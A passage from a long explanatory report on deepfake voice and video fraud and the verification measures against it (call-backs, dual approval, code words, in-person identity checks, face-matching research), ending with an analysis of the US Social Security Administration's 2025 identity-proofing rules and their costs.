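In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to Motor1, they didn't come from Vigna's usual number, and the impostor tried to explain why when he phoned. He imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and asked for help with a confidential currency-hedging transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the executive noticed a slight mechanical quality in the voice and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.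 The caller hung up.

The executive reportedly exposed the fraud by asking a personal question rather than by calling back. Calling Vigna's usual number would have worked just as well, without the executive needing to notice anything odd about the voice. Under a strict call-back rule, the unfamiliar number alone would have been reason enough to stop.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits the executive's simple test with preventing what could have been a major loss. That is fair, but few companies could rely on the same test. The executive knew Vigna well enough to have talked about books with him days before. The Arup employee was dealing with a chief financial officer on another continent and may have had no such conversation to ask about. Asking a question also helps only someone who is already suspicious, whereas staff can follow a call-back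 rule without suspecting anything.

### The fake lawyers of 2024 to 2026

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million from companies (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The account that follows comes from the prosecution. No court has convicted any of the three in this case, and lawyers for one, Guy Sheetrit, deny the charges.

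The method resembles the 2020 theft. An accounting employee received an email, supposedly from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The fraudsters then called by phone or video, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The fake executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm, and a member of the group posing as that lawyer gave the wire instructions. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that one defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

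The fake lawyer gives an employee with doubts someone to ask. The employee may even place the call herself, so it feels like verification, but the number came from the fraudsters. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, an analysis for a British consultancy, argues that the second voice was meant to stop anyone checking. The story also discourages the employee from asking colleagues, since a confidential deal with a nondisclosure agreement seems to forbid it.

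In October 2024 the operations department of a New York investment firm stopped a fraudulent $2.85 million transfer that an employee had already authorized, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026). The case supports two-person approval, provided that the second person is not part of the conversation with the fraudster. Other companies lost money, including a British technology company (about $11.5 million) and a Florida pet food company ($5.2 million).

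The indictment alleges that the group targeted thousands of companies. If a typical loss was around $5 million, about 25 of them paid. Nobody outside the other companies knows how many were saved by a call-back, and how many by a spam filter or a clerk who ignored the email. Measuring how well call-backs work would require those numbers.

Senior executives can be deceived too. In a case from September 2026, fraudsters used a voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message to move €95 million out of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, according to TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message*. The chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, according to *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone made a call-back. If the real chairman passed the instruction to staff, a call to him would have confirmed it. Exposing the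 fraud would then have required a call to the person the fraudsters were imitating, or to the lawyer's firm through its public switchboard.

### When the person who answers is the one deceived

The Fideuram case points to a general limit of call-backs. They confirm that an instruction came from the person who answers the phone, but not that the person had good reason to give it. If Arup's bank had phoned the employee in Hong Kong to confirm the transfer, he would have said yes, at least until he checked with head office. To stop the fraud, the employee needed to call the chief financial officer.

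In authorized payment fraud against private customers, the genuine account holder usually believes the fraudster's story. Fraudsters often also prepare victims for the bank's questions, for example by telling a customer that she is helping with an investigation into corrupt bank staff.

A bank's call-back can do more when the customer's story involves a real person who can be contacted to check it. If a woman is sending $9,000 because her son has supposedly been in an accident, the bank can ask her to hang up and ring her son on his usual number. Someone who has supposedly heard from the police can call the police station. In these cases the bank's call is useful mainly because it prompts the customer to make a second call.

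In an investment scam, the customer has no trusted person to call back. She chose the fake trading platform herself and may have watched fake profits grow on it for months, and anyone she contacts there is part of the scam. Call-backs are much better suited to companies, where an instruction is usually sent in the name of a specific person whose number is on file.

When a customer will confirm any payment, the bank has to question the story behind it, or delay the payment until she has had time to think or talk to someone else. Branch staff sometimes do this face to face, and a phone agent can do some of it by asking open questions, such as how she first heard of an investment. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that software should decide which payments to hold, so that people can spend their time on the doubtful ones.

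Their example shows why banks can't do this for every payment. A hypothetical regional bank reviews 800 fraud alerts a day at 15 minutes each, and about 90 percent are false alarms. That takes 200 hours of staff time a day, 180 of them spent on false alarms. They estimate that an AI assistant that groups and summarizes the alerts could halve the number needing manual review and cut each review to nine minutes, reducing the total to 60 hours. These figures are projections, but they give a sense of how much staff time human checking takes when fraud is rare.

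Checking before the money leaves is also important. Jagtiani and colleagues cite the Association for Financial Professionals' 2025 survey, in which only 22 percent of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of the money they lost to payments fraud in 2024, down from 41 percent the year before.

### Who bears the loss under US law

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs most wire transfers between companies and their banks in the United States. Under Article 4A, a bank and its customer can agree on a "security procedure" for verifying that a payment order really comes from the customer. The statute's examples include call-backs, codes and encryption. Comparing a signature with a specimen does not count as a security procedure on its own. Under 2022 amendments that many states have enacted, requiring an order to come from a known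 email address or phone number does not count on its own either.

The agreed procedure determines who pays when a fraudster sends a payment order in the customer's name. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorized payment, but the customer bears the loss if the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraudster did not get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information, but this is hard to prove.

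The judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's size and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers do. A customer that turns down a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it will generally bear the resulting loss.

A federal appeals court applied that rule in 2014 in *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth*. The bank had offered Choice, a Missouri escrow company, dual control, under which one user enters a wire transfer and a second approves it. Choice declined, partly because one of the two might be out of the office. Thieves later stole an employee's login and sent $440,000 to Cyprus, and the court held Choice responsible for the loss. A small company that declines dual control because it is inconvenient can therefore be liable for the whole amount.

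In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), another appeals court ruled against the bank, holding that its security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The court found that the bank had weakened its security questions by asking them on practically every transaction, which gave spyware on the customer's computer many chances to record the answers. The bank's system had also flagged the fraudulent payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank had acted on the warnings.

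None of this helps a company whose own employee sends the money after a deepfake call. If the employee had the authority to make the payment, the order is the company's own, and the bank did nothing wrong by carrying it out. A company can protect itself better by agreeing in writing with its bank that large orders require either two approvals or a call from the bank to a second named officer. If the bank then pays on one person's word, the company has a much stronger claim. The agreement also makes the fraud less likely to succeed, because the second officer was not on the call with the fake chief executive.

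Consumers are in a similar position. Federal rules on electronic payments protect them against transfers they did not authorize, but generally not against transfers they were tricked into making themselves. In Britain, by contrast, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers and very small businesses that fall for authorized payment fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. British banks therefore have a direct financial reason to question a payment that the customer has already confirmed.

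### Family code words

Calling a relative's usual number doesn't always settle whether a panicked call is genuine. The caller may say that his phone is broken or that the police have taken it, which would explain why he is calling from a strange number and why nobody answers the usual one. A code word still works in that situation. In a December 2024 public announcement about criminals' use of generative AI, the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase for verifying one another's identity. It also advised people to hang up on anyone claiming to be from their bank and call the bank on a number they had looked up themselves.

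Xataka On, a technology site, likens the Ferrari executive's question to these family passwords. But someone has to invent a personal question under pressure, and the answer may be on social media or in stolen emails. A password is ready in advance and appears nowhere else, as long as the family agrees on it in person and keeps it out of group chats.

The person who receives the call should ask for the code word and never say it first, since a fraudster may ask, "What's our word again?" For large company payments, the security vendor guide *Deepfake Voice Calls* (Sreedharan, 2026) recommends a code phrase above a set amount, in addition to the call-back and a second approver. It advises agreeing on the phrase beforehand, never on the call itself.

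The main weakness of a family word is that people forget it, especially when they are frightened. If a parent or the real son can't remember the word, the parent can still try his usual number again, call someone who might be with him, or wait. Each of these gives the parent more time to discover the fraud.

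## Checking identity in person

A stranger who wants to open an account, claim a benefit or start a job has no number on file to call back, so they are usually asked to bring an identity document to an office. This stops almost all impostors who can only work remotely. It is less effective against those willing to turn up, because staff often fail to notice when the photo shows someone else.

### What turning up establishes

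Physical presence establishes that a living person is at a particular place at a particular time. A remote checker can only infer this from video that the applicant's own device sends, and a fraudster can replace that video using a virtual camera. At a counter, the clerk sees the applicant directly and any camera belongs to the office, so a fraudster has no feed to replace.

Requiring people to appear in person also limits how many attempts one person can make. Software can submit hundreds of applications in an hour, but a person can visit only one counter at a time and may meet the same clerk when returning under a new name.

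Checking identity in person still depends on whether the document is genuine and whether the face matches the photo. The document is easier to check in person because the clerk can feel it, tilt it to see the hologram and read its chip. A fraudster therefore needs a physical document, whereas many online checks accept a photograph of one. Comparing the face with the photo is hardly easier at a counter than on a screen.

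### What the US standard requires

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the identity-proofing rules that US federal agencies follow, and many companies use them too. The volume on proofing, SP 800-63A, reached its fourth revision in July 2025 and defines three identity assurance levels.

NextgenID (2026), an identity-proofing vendor, summarizes how the levels differ. Level 1 requires one piece of evidence and allows any kind of proofing, including an unstaffed online process. Level 2 requires stronger evidence, such as one document of the highest grade or two of the next grade down, but the applicant can still do everything online, unsupervised. Level 3 has the same evidence requirements as level 2 and adds an in-person visit, where a trained agent must supervise the applicant, verify that the strongest document belongs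 to them, and collect a biometric sample, such as a facial image or fingerprints, for the provider to keep.

NIST also allows an agent to supervise remotely by video if the applicant is at a station that the provider controls, with built-in scanners and protection against tampering. A fraudster can install a virtual camera on his own laptop but not on such a station.

At level 2, NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* let staff compare the face with the document in person, over live video, or afterwards from stored images. For a later comparison, the provider must also check that a live person and a physical document were in front of the camera. Level 2 therefore accepts a live video session in place of a visit, even though face-swapping programs now work in real time. According to iProov (2026), which sells checks of this kind, the new revision also makes detecting injected video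 mandatory at the higher levels, though this reduces the risk only as far as the detection works.

NIST allows face-comparison software to wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Its guidelines require training for staff who compare faces but set no such limit for them. The software limit is less strict than it sounds, because impostors can choose victims who resemble them. Still, experiments on trained staff have found error rates hundreds of times higher than that limit.

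### How well trained staff match faces

In the best-known experiment, described in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 34 students posed as applicants at the desks of 30 officers in the Sydney passport office. Each student handed over a numbered card, which brought up a photo on the officer's laptop. Half the time the photo showed the student, and otherwise it showed a similar-looking student of the same sex. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photo matched. The students couldn't see the screen, so they couldn't give themselves away by looking nervous.

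The officers accepted 14 percent of the wrong photos and rejected 6 percent of the right ones. They averaged more than eight years in the job, and nearly all had completed training in comparing faces, but the longer-serving officers were no more accurate. The researchers suspect that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

Parts of the test were easier than real work. The photos were only days old, and each impostor's photo was the closest match among 17 or fewer students, while a criminal can search through thousands of stolen identities. Half the photos also showed the wrong person, and some laboratory studies, including one by Papesh and Goldinger in 2014, have found that people miss more impostors when impostors are rare. But a real clerk has more than ten seconds and can ask questions.

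Older photos make honest people harder to recognize. In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared recent portraits with photos that were two years old or came from official documents. Together, they recognized only 71 percent of the matching pairs. The officers did no better overall than the students, though they took much longer. Some officers got everything right, while others scored below 70 percent on a test where guessing would score 50 percent. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability to match faces, which they expect to help more than the existing training.

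Staff get worse at matching faces to ID photos over a long shift. *Face matching in a long task*, a 2015 study, tested enforced breaks and switching desks, and neither kept accuracy from falling. This is a bigger problem at a border or a busy benefits office than in a bank branch that opens three accounts a day.

Software can help, but much depends on how well staff use it. Some passport offices run each new photo through a program that searches their database and lists the most similar faces, so that staff can spot someone applying under a second name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, from 2015, tested this task with real passport photos. Untrained students made mistakes on more than half the lists, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by about 20 percentage points.

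Staff can also defer to face-matching software. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people judged pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were correct, but people were less accurate when the label was wrong. A clerk who sees the software's result before judging the match is therefore a weaker check than one who decides first.

Combining a person with an algorithm works well when the person is skilled and has time. In a 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of NIST, forensic facial examiners had up to three months to compare 20 difficult pairs of photos. Their median AUC was 0.93, against 0.68 for students. The best algorithm scored about 0.96, and pairing it with one examiner worked better than pairing two examiners. A bank can't take months over an account application, but it could run a good algorithm on images from its own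 camera and send doubtful cases to its best face-matcher.

### Blended photos in genuine documents

A face morph is a photo that blends two people's faces to resemble both. Where a country lets applicants supply their own passport photo, one person can apply with a morph and receive a genuine passport that an accomplice can also use. A clerk who checks the passport will find nothing wrong with the document, and its chip will confirm that the photo is the one the government approved.

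In 2017, Robertson, Kramer and Burton tested how well people detect morphs, which are images that blend two faces. Viewers who did not know about morphs accepted an even blend as a match about two-thirds of the time. After brief instruction, the rate fell to about a fifth. But in 2019, Kramer and colleagues used more polished morphs and found that training helped little. People who compared a morph with a person in front of them accepted it about half the time.

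An in-person visit works better when the passport photo is taken than at a later stage. If an official takes the photo, or a photographer sends it directly to the passport office, the applicant has no chance to alter it. Germany has required one of these two methods since May 2025.

### Which impostors a visit catches

How many impostors a visit would stop depends mostly on what they have to bring with them. The table gives rough estimates.

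| Impostor | Share a visit would stop |
|---|---|
| Program or fraudster abroad with nobody to send | Nearly all |
| Person with only a copy of someone's document | Most, if staff check documents properly |
| Person with a stranger's genuine document | About 85 percent |
| Person with a lookalike's document or a good morph | Perhaps half |
| Recruit using their own name and document | None |

The 85 percent comes from the Sydney experiment, and the "perhaps half" from the 2019 work on morphs. No comparable experiment covers the other rows, which are judgments.

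Impostors with genuine documents have become a more common problem. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, a 2018 review, explains that impostors used to insert their own photo into a stolen passport. Modern passports make that difficult, so an impostor is better off using the unaltered passport of someone who looks similar.

Errors also affect honest applicants. If 10,000 people visited an office and 100 were impostors with strangers' documents, staff with the Sydney error rates would catch 86 impostors and wrongly suspect 594 honest people, so about seven of every eight people they suspected would be honest. In the same number of video calls, BitMind's deepfake detector, at its strict setting, would stop about 24 impostors and 99 honest customers. Mistakes are easier to put right during a visit, since the clerk can ask for a second document or fetch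 a colleague. But compulsory visits burden people who live far from an office or cannot travel, as the dispute over Social Security's 2025 rules showed.

### The 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, began letting customers sign up with a selfie in 2015. According to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*, a director of the bank praised the process as quick because customers could join "without visiting a bank branch." Ten years later, a man from Amsterdam used the selfie check to open 47 accounts in other people's names.

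DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), a report on a court hearing in March, describes how the man opened the accounts. The bank asked applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. He collected some documents from social media and got others by advertising an Amsterdam flat on the classifieds site Marktplaats and requiring people who inquired to send a copy of their ID. He then submitted doctored images of his own face.

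The fraud was discovered when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. According to *Deepfake Bank Fraud* by Brightside, a company that sells security training, a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the software had missed it. The man told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had created the images by controlling his computer remotely.

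The Amsterdam court convicted him on June 17, 2026, and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a digest of a report in the newspaper De Stentor, reports that criminals used the accounts for, among other things, bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff. The court also ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). In March prosecutors had asked for €6,240.

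An in-person check might have prevented this. The fraudster had copies of most of his victims' documents, but copies would have been useless at a counter, so he would have needed dozens of physical forgeries. These would probably have carried his own photo, so the clerk could not have caught him by comparing it with his face and would have had to detect the forgery by examining the document. iProov reports that police found dozens of fake IDs in his car, so he may have been able to make forgeries, though it is much harder to make one with a working chip signed by the issuing government.

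He would also have had to appear 47 times under 47 names, and he could not have posed as the women. According to iProov, CCTV showed him depositing large sums of cash into the fraudulent accounts. But the footage did not stop the fraud while the bank had no reason to connect him with the names on the accounts.

iProov and Brightside describe a Hong Kong ring whose members merged their own faces with the photos on 21 stolen identity cards and made 44 applications for bank accounts, of which about 30 succeeded. Police arrested eight people in April 2025. If the members had instead taken the cards to a branch, and clerks had matched faces as accurately as the Sydney officers, about six applications would have succeeded. If the clerks had also called the police at each refusal, they would probably have caught a member on the first day.

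The bank had cheaper options than requiring every new customer to visit a branch. It mailed out debit cards, according to Brightside, so it could have required new customers to show ID to a courier or at a post office before receiving one. It could also have had applicants scan their passport chips at home with their phones, which would have made copies of passports useless. iProov, which sells fake-selfie detection, argues that better detection would have stopped the fraud. That may be true, but the bank would then need to keep up with each new generation of fakes.

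None of these measures would stop fraudsters from switching to recruits who open accounts for them. In 2025, Vietnamese police arrested 14 people accused of laundering about $38 million. The gang's leader had hired local people to open bank accounts in their own names and provide a 30-second video, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder 39m*. Police say the gang used AI to create fake face scans, which would have let it operate the accounts without the account holders. Each recruit could have opened an account at a branch and passed every identity check honestly.

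### Bank staff who question customers

Identity checks can't stop authorized payment fraud, because the customer at the counter is the real account holder. But in person, staff can also ask her what the money is for. British banks and police have built a procedure around such questions, the Banking Protocol, which began as a London pilot in 2016 and covered the whole country by 2018.

Branch staff learn to look for signs of fraud, such as an elderly customer who is making an unusually large withdrawal or seems to be following instructions. They take the customer aside and ask about the payment. If they still suspect fraud, they call the emergency number and use an agreed phrase, and police come to the branch. An officer can reassure a customer who was told by a caller not to trust bank staff, and may arrest a fraudster waiting outside to collect the cash.

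UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, credited the scheme with preventing more than £100 million of fraud by the autumn of 2020 and more than £200 million by 2022, along with roughly 1,000 arrests. That is about £40 million a year, or around a tenth of what authorized payment fraud cost British customers in a typical year of that period. The comparison is loose because the scheme also covers cash withdrawals, which the fraud totals largely leave out. The savings are the sums customers were about to withdraw or send, and some customers might have changed their minds anyway. UK Finance's totals also leave out customers whom staff questioned and then allowed to go ahead, so they do not show what share of victims the scheme catches.

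The questions staff ask and the police response seem to matter more than the visit to the bank itself. In The Cut in 2024, the American journalist Charlotte Cowles described withdrawing $50,000 for a man who claimed to work for the CIA, while he listened through the phone in her pocket. The teller raised her eyebrows but handed over the money with a leaflet warning about scams, and Cowles gave the cash to a stranger in a car.

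Staff may do better if they ask the customer to put her phone away and take her to a private room before questioning her. Delaying the payment also helps. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which gives staff time to contact a relative or the police after the customer has gone home. But the protocol works best where people still use branches, and British banks have closed more than 6,000 of them since 2015.

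### Job applicants who never appear

Employers who hire remotely can give an impostor a salary and access to their systems without ever meeting him. The best-documented cases involve North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under borrowed or stolen identities to earn money for their government. The employer ships a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it switched on so the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of such computers a laptop farm.

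In June 2025, the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In July, a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm from her Arizona home, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation had helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

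Video interviews do not reliably expose job applicants who use someone else's identity. KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to resist fraud, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant's photo was a stock picture altered with AI, and the background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

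A worker in Pyongyang or a Chinese border city cannot easily attend an interview in Chicago. In January 2025, the FBI advised employers to complete as much of their hiring and onboarding as possible in person. An employer needs to bring in only the person it is about to hire, and that trip might cost $600, or 0.4 percent of a $150,000 salary.

US employers must inspect new employees' identity and work documents, which used to mean handling the originals with the employee present. Since August 2023, employers enrolled in E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work, have been able to examine copies and then see the documents over live video. This saves remote staff a trip, but it removes one of the few points at which an impostor had to present a physical document in person.

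Accomplices can appear on a worker's behalf, however. In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty to lending their identities to overseas IT workers and keeping company laptops at their homes. Two of them also attended drug tests in the workers' place. The men had real documents in their own names, so an ID check would not have caught them.

The employer therefore has to check that the person who visits is the person who will do the work. An in-person technical interview is a good way to do this, because a stand-in would have to be able to do the job to pass. The employer can also hand over the laptop and take a photo at the meeting, and have the interviewer join the new employee's first video calls. A face-swapping program could still imitate the stand-in on those calls, so a second visit some weeks later would be worthwhile for a job with access to sensitive systems.

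Some employers are returning to in-person interviews to prevent cheating rather than impersonation. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one round in person, largely because remote candidates were using AI to answer coding questions. Cheating and impersonation overlap. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 job candidates by Gartner, a research firm, 6 percent admitted that they had posed as someone else in an interview or had someone pose as them. The true share is probably higher, since people rarely confess to fraud in surveys. No employer has published a comparison of fake hires before and after it brought back in-person interviews.

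## What it costs to send everyone to an office: Social Security in 2025

An employer who flies in a new hire pays for one trip, but a benefits agency that requires everyone to appear in person makes millions of people travel, nearly all of them honest. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits to about 70 million people, announced such a rule in March 2025 and withdrew most of it within a month. Its filings and some leaked internal figures allow a rough estimate of what the visits would cost and how much fraud they could stop.

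### Visits per fraud stopped

A useful measure of a check that applies to everyone is the number of visits it requires for each fraud it stops, which depends mainly on how common fraud is. If one transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent and a visit stops 90 percent of frauds, the agency needs about 11,000 visits to stop one fraud. If one transaction in 100 is fraudulent, it needs about 111. Better clerks make little difference where fraud is rare, because even a perfect check would need 10,000 visits per fraud at the lower rate.

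If each visit costs the public and the agency a combined $30, stopping one fraud costs about $333,000 at the lower base rate and $3,300 at the higher one. The visits are worthwhile only if a typical fraud would have cost more than that.

Screening reduces visits by requiring them only for suspicious transactions. Suppose software flags 1 percent of transactions and that group contains half of all frauds. At the lower base rate, the agency needs about 220 visits per fraud caught instead of 11,000, but the other half of the frauds go through.

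### The March plan and the April reversal

Until 2025, people could phone the Social Security Administration to apply for benefits or change their bank details, and prove their identity by answering questions about information in its records. On March 18, the agency announced in *Social Security Strengthens Identity Proofing Requirements* (2025) that it would stop accepting these answers for either purpose. People would have to prove their identity through an online account or at an office. Opening an online account generally requires photographing an identity document and taking a selfie.

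The agency argues in *What to Know about Proving Your Identity* that fraudsters can use personal data from the dark web to answer its old identity questions. The March announcement did not mention AI. The rule was aimed at alleged phone fraud in general, although an agency worried about cloned voices might well choose the same approach.

The announcement also removed a cheaper protection. The agency had been holding online direct deposit changes for 30 days, which gave beneficiaries a month to notice a change someone else had made. It now promised to process all changes within one business day.

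Part of the political pressure came from a misread statistic. On March 27, Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, said on Fox News that 40 percent of calls to change direct deposit details came from fraudsters. According to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none*, the Social Security Administration's actual figure was that 40 percent of direct deposit fraud was associated with phone calls.

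The Social Security Administration reportedly estimated that fraudsters redirected the payments of 2,000 beneficiaries in 2023. Critics cite that figure in public comments that the agency answered in its 2026 *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. If 40 percent of those cases involved a call, there were 800 phone frauds that year. The agency expects about 2.6 million people a year to ask for a direct deposit change by phone, so roughly one caller in 3,300 would be a fraudster.

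The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a left-leaning think tank, opposed the plan. CBPP's *Abruptly Eliminating Social Security Phone Services Threatens Access to Benefits* cites an agency estimate of 75,000 to 85,000 extra office visits a week, or more than 4 million a year. More than four in ten retirees applied by phone. Some people had no online option, because the agency offered no online application for survivor benefits and children could not have accounts. A newly widowed parent would have had to go to an office.

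On March 26 the agency exempted claims for disability insurance, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income (a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled) and postponed the requirement for other claims until April 14. Days before that date it dropped the requirement for retirement and survivor claims too, according to FactCheck.org's *What Are the ID Verification Changes for Social Security?* (2025). By then scammers were sending beneficiaries phishing emails that asked them to click a link to verify their identity.

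### Screening claims by software

From April 14 people could again complete any claim by phone, but software now checked their accounts for anomalies, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity at an office. The agency had screened online claims this way since July 2017, according to its *Addendum to the Supporting Statement for Emergency Paperwork Reduction Act Approval*. In April 2025 the press reported that the agency expected to flag about 70,000 of the 4.5 million claims made by phone each year, or 1.6 percent.

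Government Executive reported that, in early results, the software had flagged fewer than 1 percent of more than 110,000 phone claims, according to an internal document from May that the news site Nextgov/FCW obtained. Only two claims had a high probability of being fraudulent.

One percent of 110,000 is 1,100, so the screening required up to 550 visits per likely fraud. Sending all 110,000 claimants to an office would have required 55,000. At $30 a visit, 550 visits cost $16,500, about eight months of an average retirement benefit of roughly $2,000 a month. The screening visits might therefore have paid for themselves if each false claim would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a year.

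The delay was a bigger problem than the visits. Staff held phone claims for three days while the software ran, and according to the document, the new checks slowed retirement claims by 25 percent. If the hold applied to all 110,000 claims, claimants waited a combined 330,000 days for the agency to find two likely frauds. The agency dropped the three-day hold in May but kept the screening, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*.

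### Changing bank details

The agency kept a stricter rule for direct deposit changes, where a successful impostor immediately receives someone else's money. Since April 28, 2025, callers have needed a one-time code, the Security Authentication PIN, to make these changes.

The Social Security Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the steps. The caller joins a queue, and a member of staff rings back. The caller then logs in to an online account, generates an eight-digit code that is valid for three hours, and reads it out. The caller can give a new number for the return call, so this is not call-back verification as companies use the term. The security depends on the code, and so on the checks behind the online account. Those checks include a selfie, and a man in Amsterdam defeated that kind of check 47 times at ABN AMRO.

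People without an online account can visit an office with a driving licence, state identity card or passport. They can also ask their bank to send the new details, but AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, warns that not all banks offer this. In cases of "dire need", such as confinement to a nursing home, a manager can let the caller answer the old questions. The agency expects to grant about 89,000 of these exceptions a year.

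In April 2025 the agency expected about half of its callers not to meet the new requirement. That would mean nearly 2 million extra visits a year, according to CBPP's *Nearly 2 Million More People Will Need to Visit Social Security Offices*. The 2026 forecast is worse, with only about 529,000 of 2.6 million callers using the code successfully and 2.08 million giving up on it.

In its cost estimate, the agency counts all 2.08 million people as office visitors, but some will presumably go through their bank or log in at home, so 2 million visits is probably an upper limit. The forecast for successful users may also be too high. Just over 24,000 people succeeded in the first seven weeks, a pace of about 180,000 a year, though the agency has since improved the process.

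A comment by the disability coalition CCD (2025) suggests why so many callers would drop out. In its members' experience, the people who choose the phone are those who lack internet access or struggle with technology. A rule that makes callers go online first is therefore hardest on the people least able to do so.

### The later limits and the position in late 2026

In July 2025 the agency moved to extend the PIN to four more phone services: changing an address, checking a claim, getting a benefit letter and getting a tax statement. It described the change to the White House budget office as "non-substantive". Yet its *Justification for Non-Substantive Changes* (2025) forecast that 3.4 million people a year would decline the PIN and visit an office.

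After AARP and other groups drew attention to the plan, the agency said that the PIN was optional and that this had always been its intention, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). That claim is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 3.4 million visits.

The confusion continued into August. According to Government Executive's *SSA said it removed strict ID requirements on its phone line* (2025), the agency stated in a filing that it had also removed the PIN requirement for direct deposit changes, but its internal instructions still required staff to ask for one. In 2026 the agency confirmed that callers need the PIN only for direct deposit changes, and said it had no plans to extend the stricter checks.

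In late 2026, people can claim benefits by phone unless the software flags them, but they need an online account or an exception to change their bank details by phone. This requirement also affects people the government is moving off paper checks, because they have to set up direct deposit.

Meanwhile, the agency plans to cut office visits from more than 31 million in the 2025 fiscal year to at most 15 million in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Social Security wants about 15 million fewer visits in its field offices* (2025). Two million visits for bank details would use up about an eighth of the 2026 limit. The agency says it has not permanently closed any local office since January 2025, but it has cut staff. Biometric Update's *Social Security Administration’s digital wall will deny access to beneficiaries* reports that field offices lost nearly 2,000 employees and that another 1,000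 were reassigned to the national phone line.

### Whether the visits pay for themselves

Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner in the spring of 2025, said that the agency was losing more than $100 million a year to direct deposit fraud. Spread over 2 million visits, that is about $50 each, so even if the visits prevented all of the fraud, they would have to cost no more than that to break even.

By the agency's own figures, a visitor spends 23 minutes waiting and nine minutes being served, which is worth about $12.50 at the agency's rate of $23.47 an hour. Staff time adds about $5. The agency leaves out travel because it counts that in another filing. CBPP's *Trump Administration Plans to Force Millions More Seniors and People With Disabilities* estimated that the 5.3 million total extra trips under the wider July plan would take nearly 3 million hours, or 34 minutes each. At the same hourly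 rate, that adds about $13, for a total of about $31 per visit before fuel, fares and the time of anyone who drives the visitor.

At $31 a visit, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented all direct deposit fraud. But the PIN requirement covers phone calls, and the agency estimates that about 60 percent of the fraud did not involve a call. The table shows how much the break-even cost depends on the share of fraud the requirement covers, assuming 2 million visits.

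| Losses prevented each year | Break-even cost per visit |
|---|---|
| All direct deposit fraud ($100 million) | $50 |
| All phone fraud ($40 million) | $20 |
| Half of phone fraud ($20 million) | $10 |
| All phone fraud, if it tripled ($120 million) | $60 |

If the rule prevents only phone fraud, it costs more than it saves. The gap is wider if the agency would have recovered some of the stolen money anyway, and CBPP cites a report by the agency's inspector general that the agency often recovers such money.

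These calculations depend on the loss figure, which may be wrong. If 2,000 victims lost $100 million, the average loss was $50,000, or about two years of average benefits. That seems too high, since most people would notice a missing payment, so the estimates of victims and losses probably cover different years or define the fraud differently. With 800 phone frauds a year, the rule would require 2,500 visits for each one. If the average theft were $4,000 instead, $40 million in phone losses would mean 10,000 frauds and 200 visits for each. At $31 a visit, those 200 visits would cost $6,200, still more than the theft.

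### The agency's case

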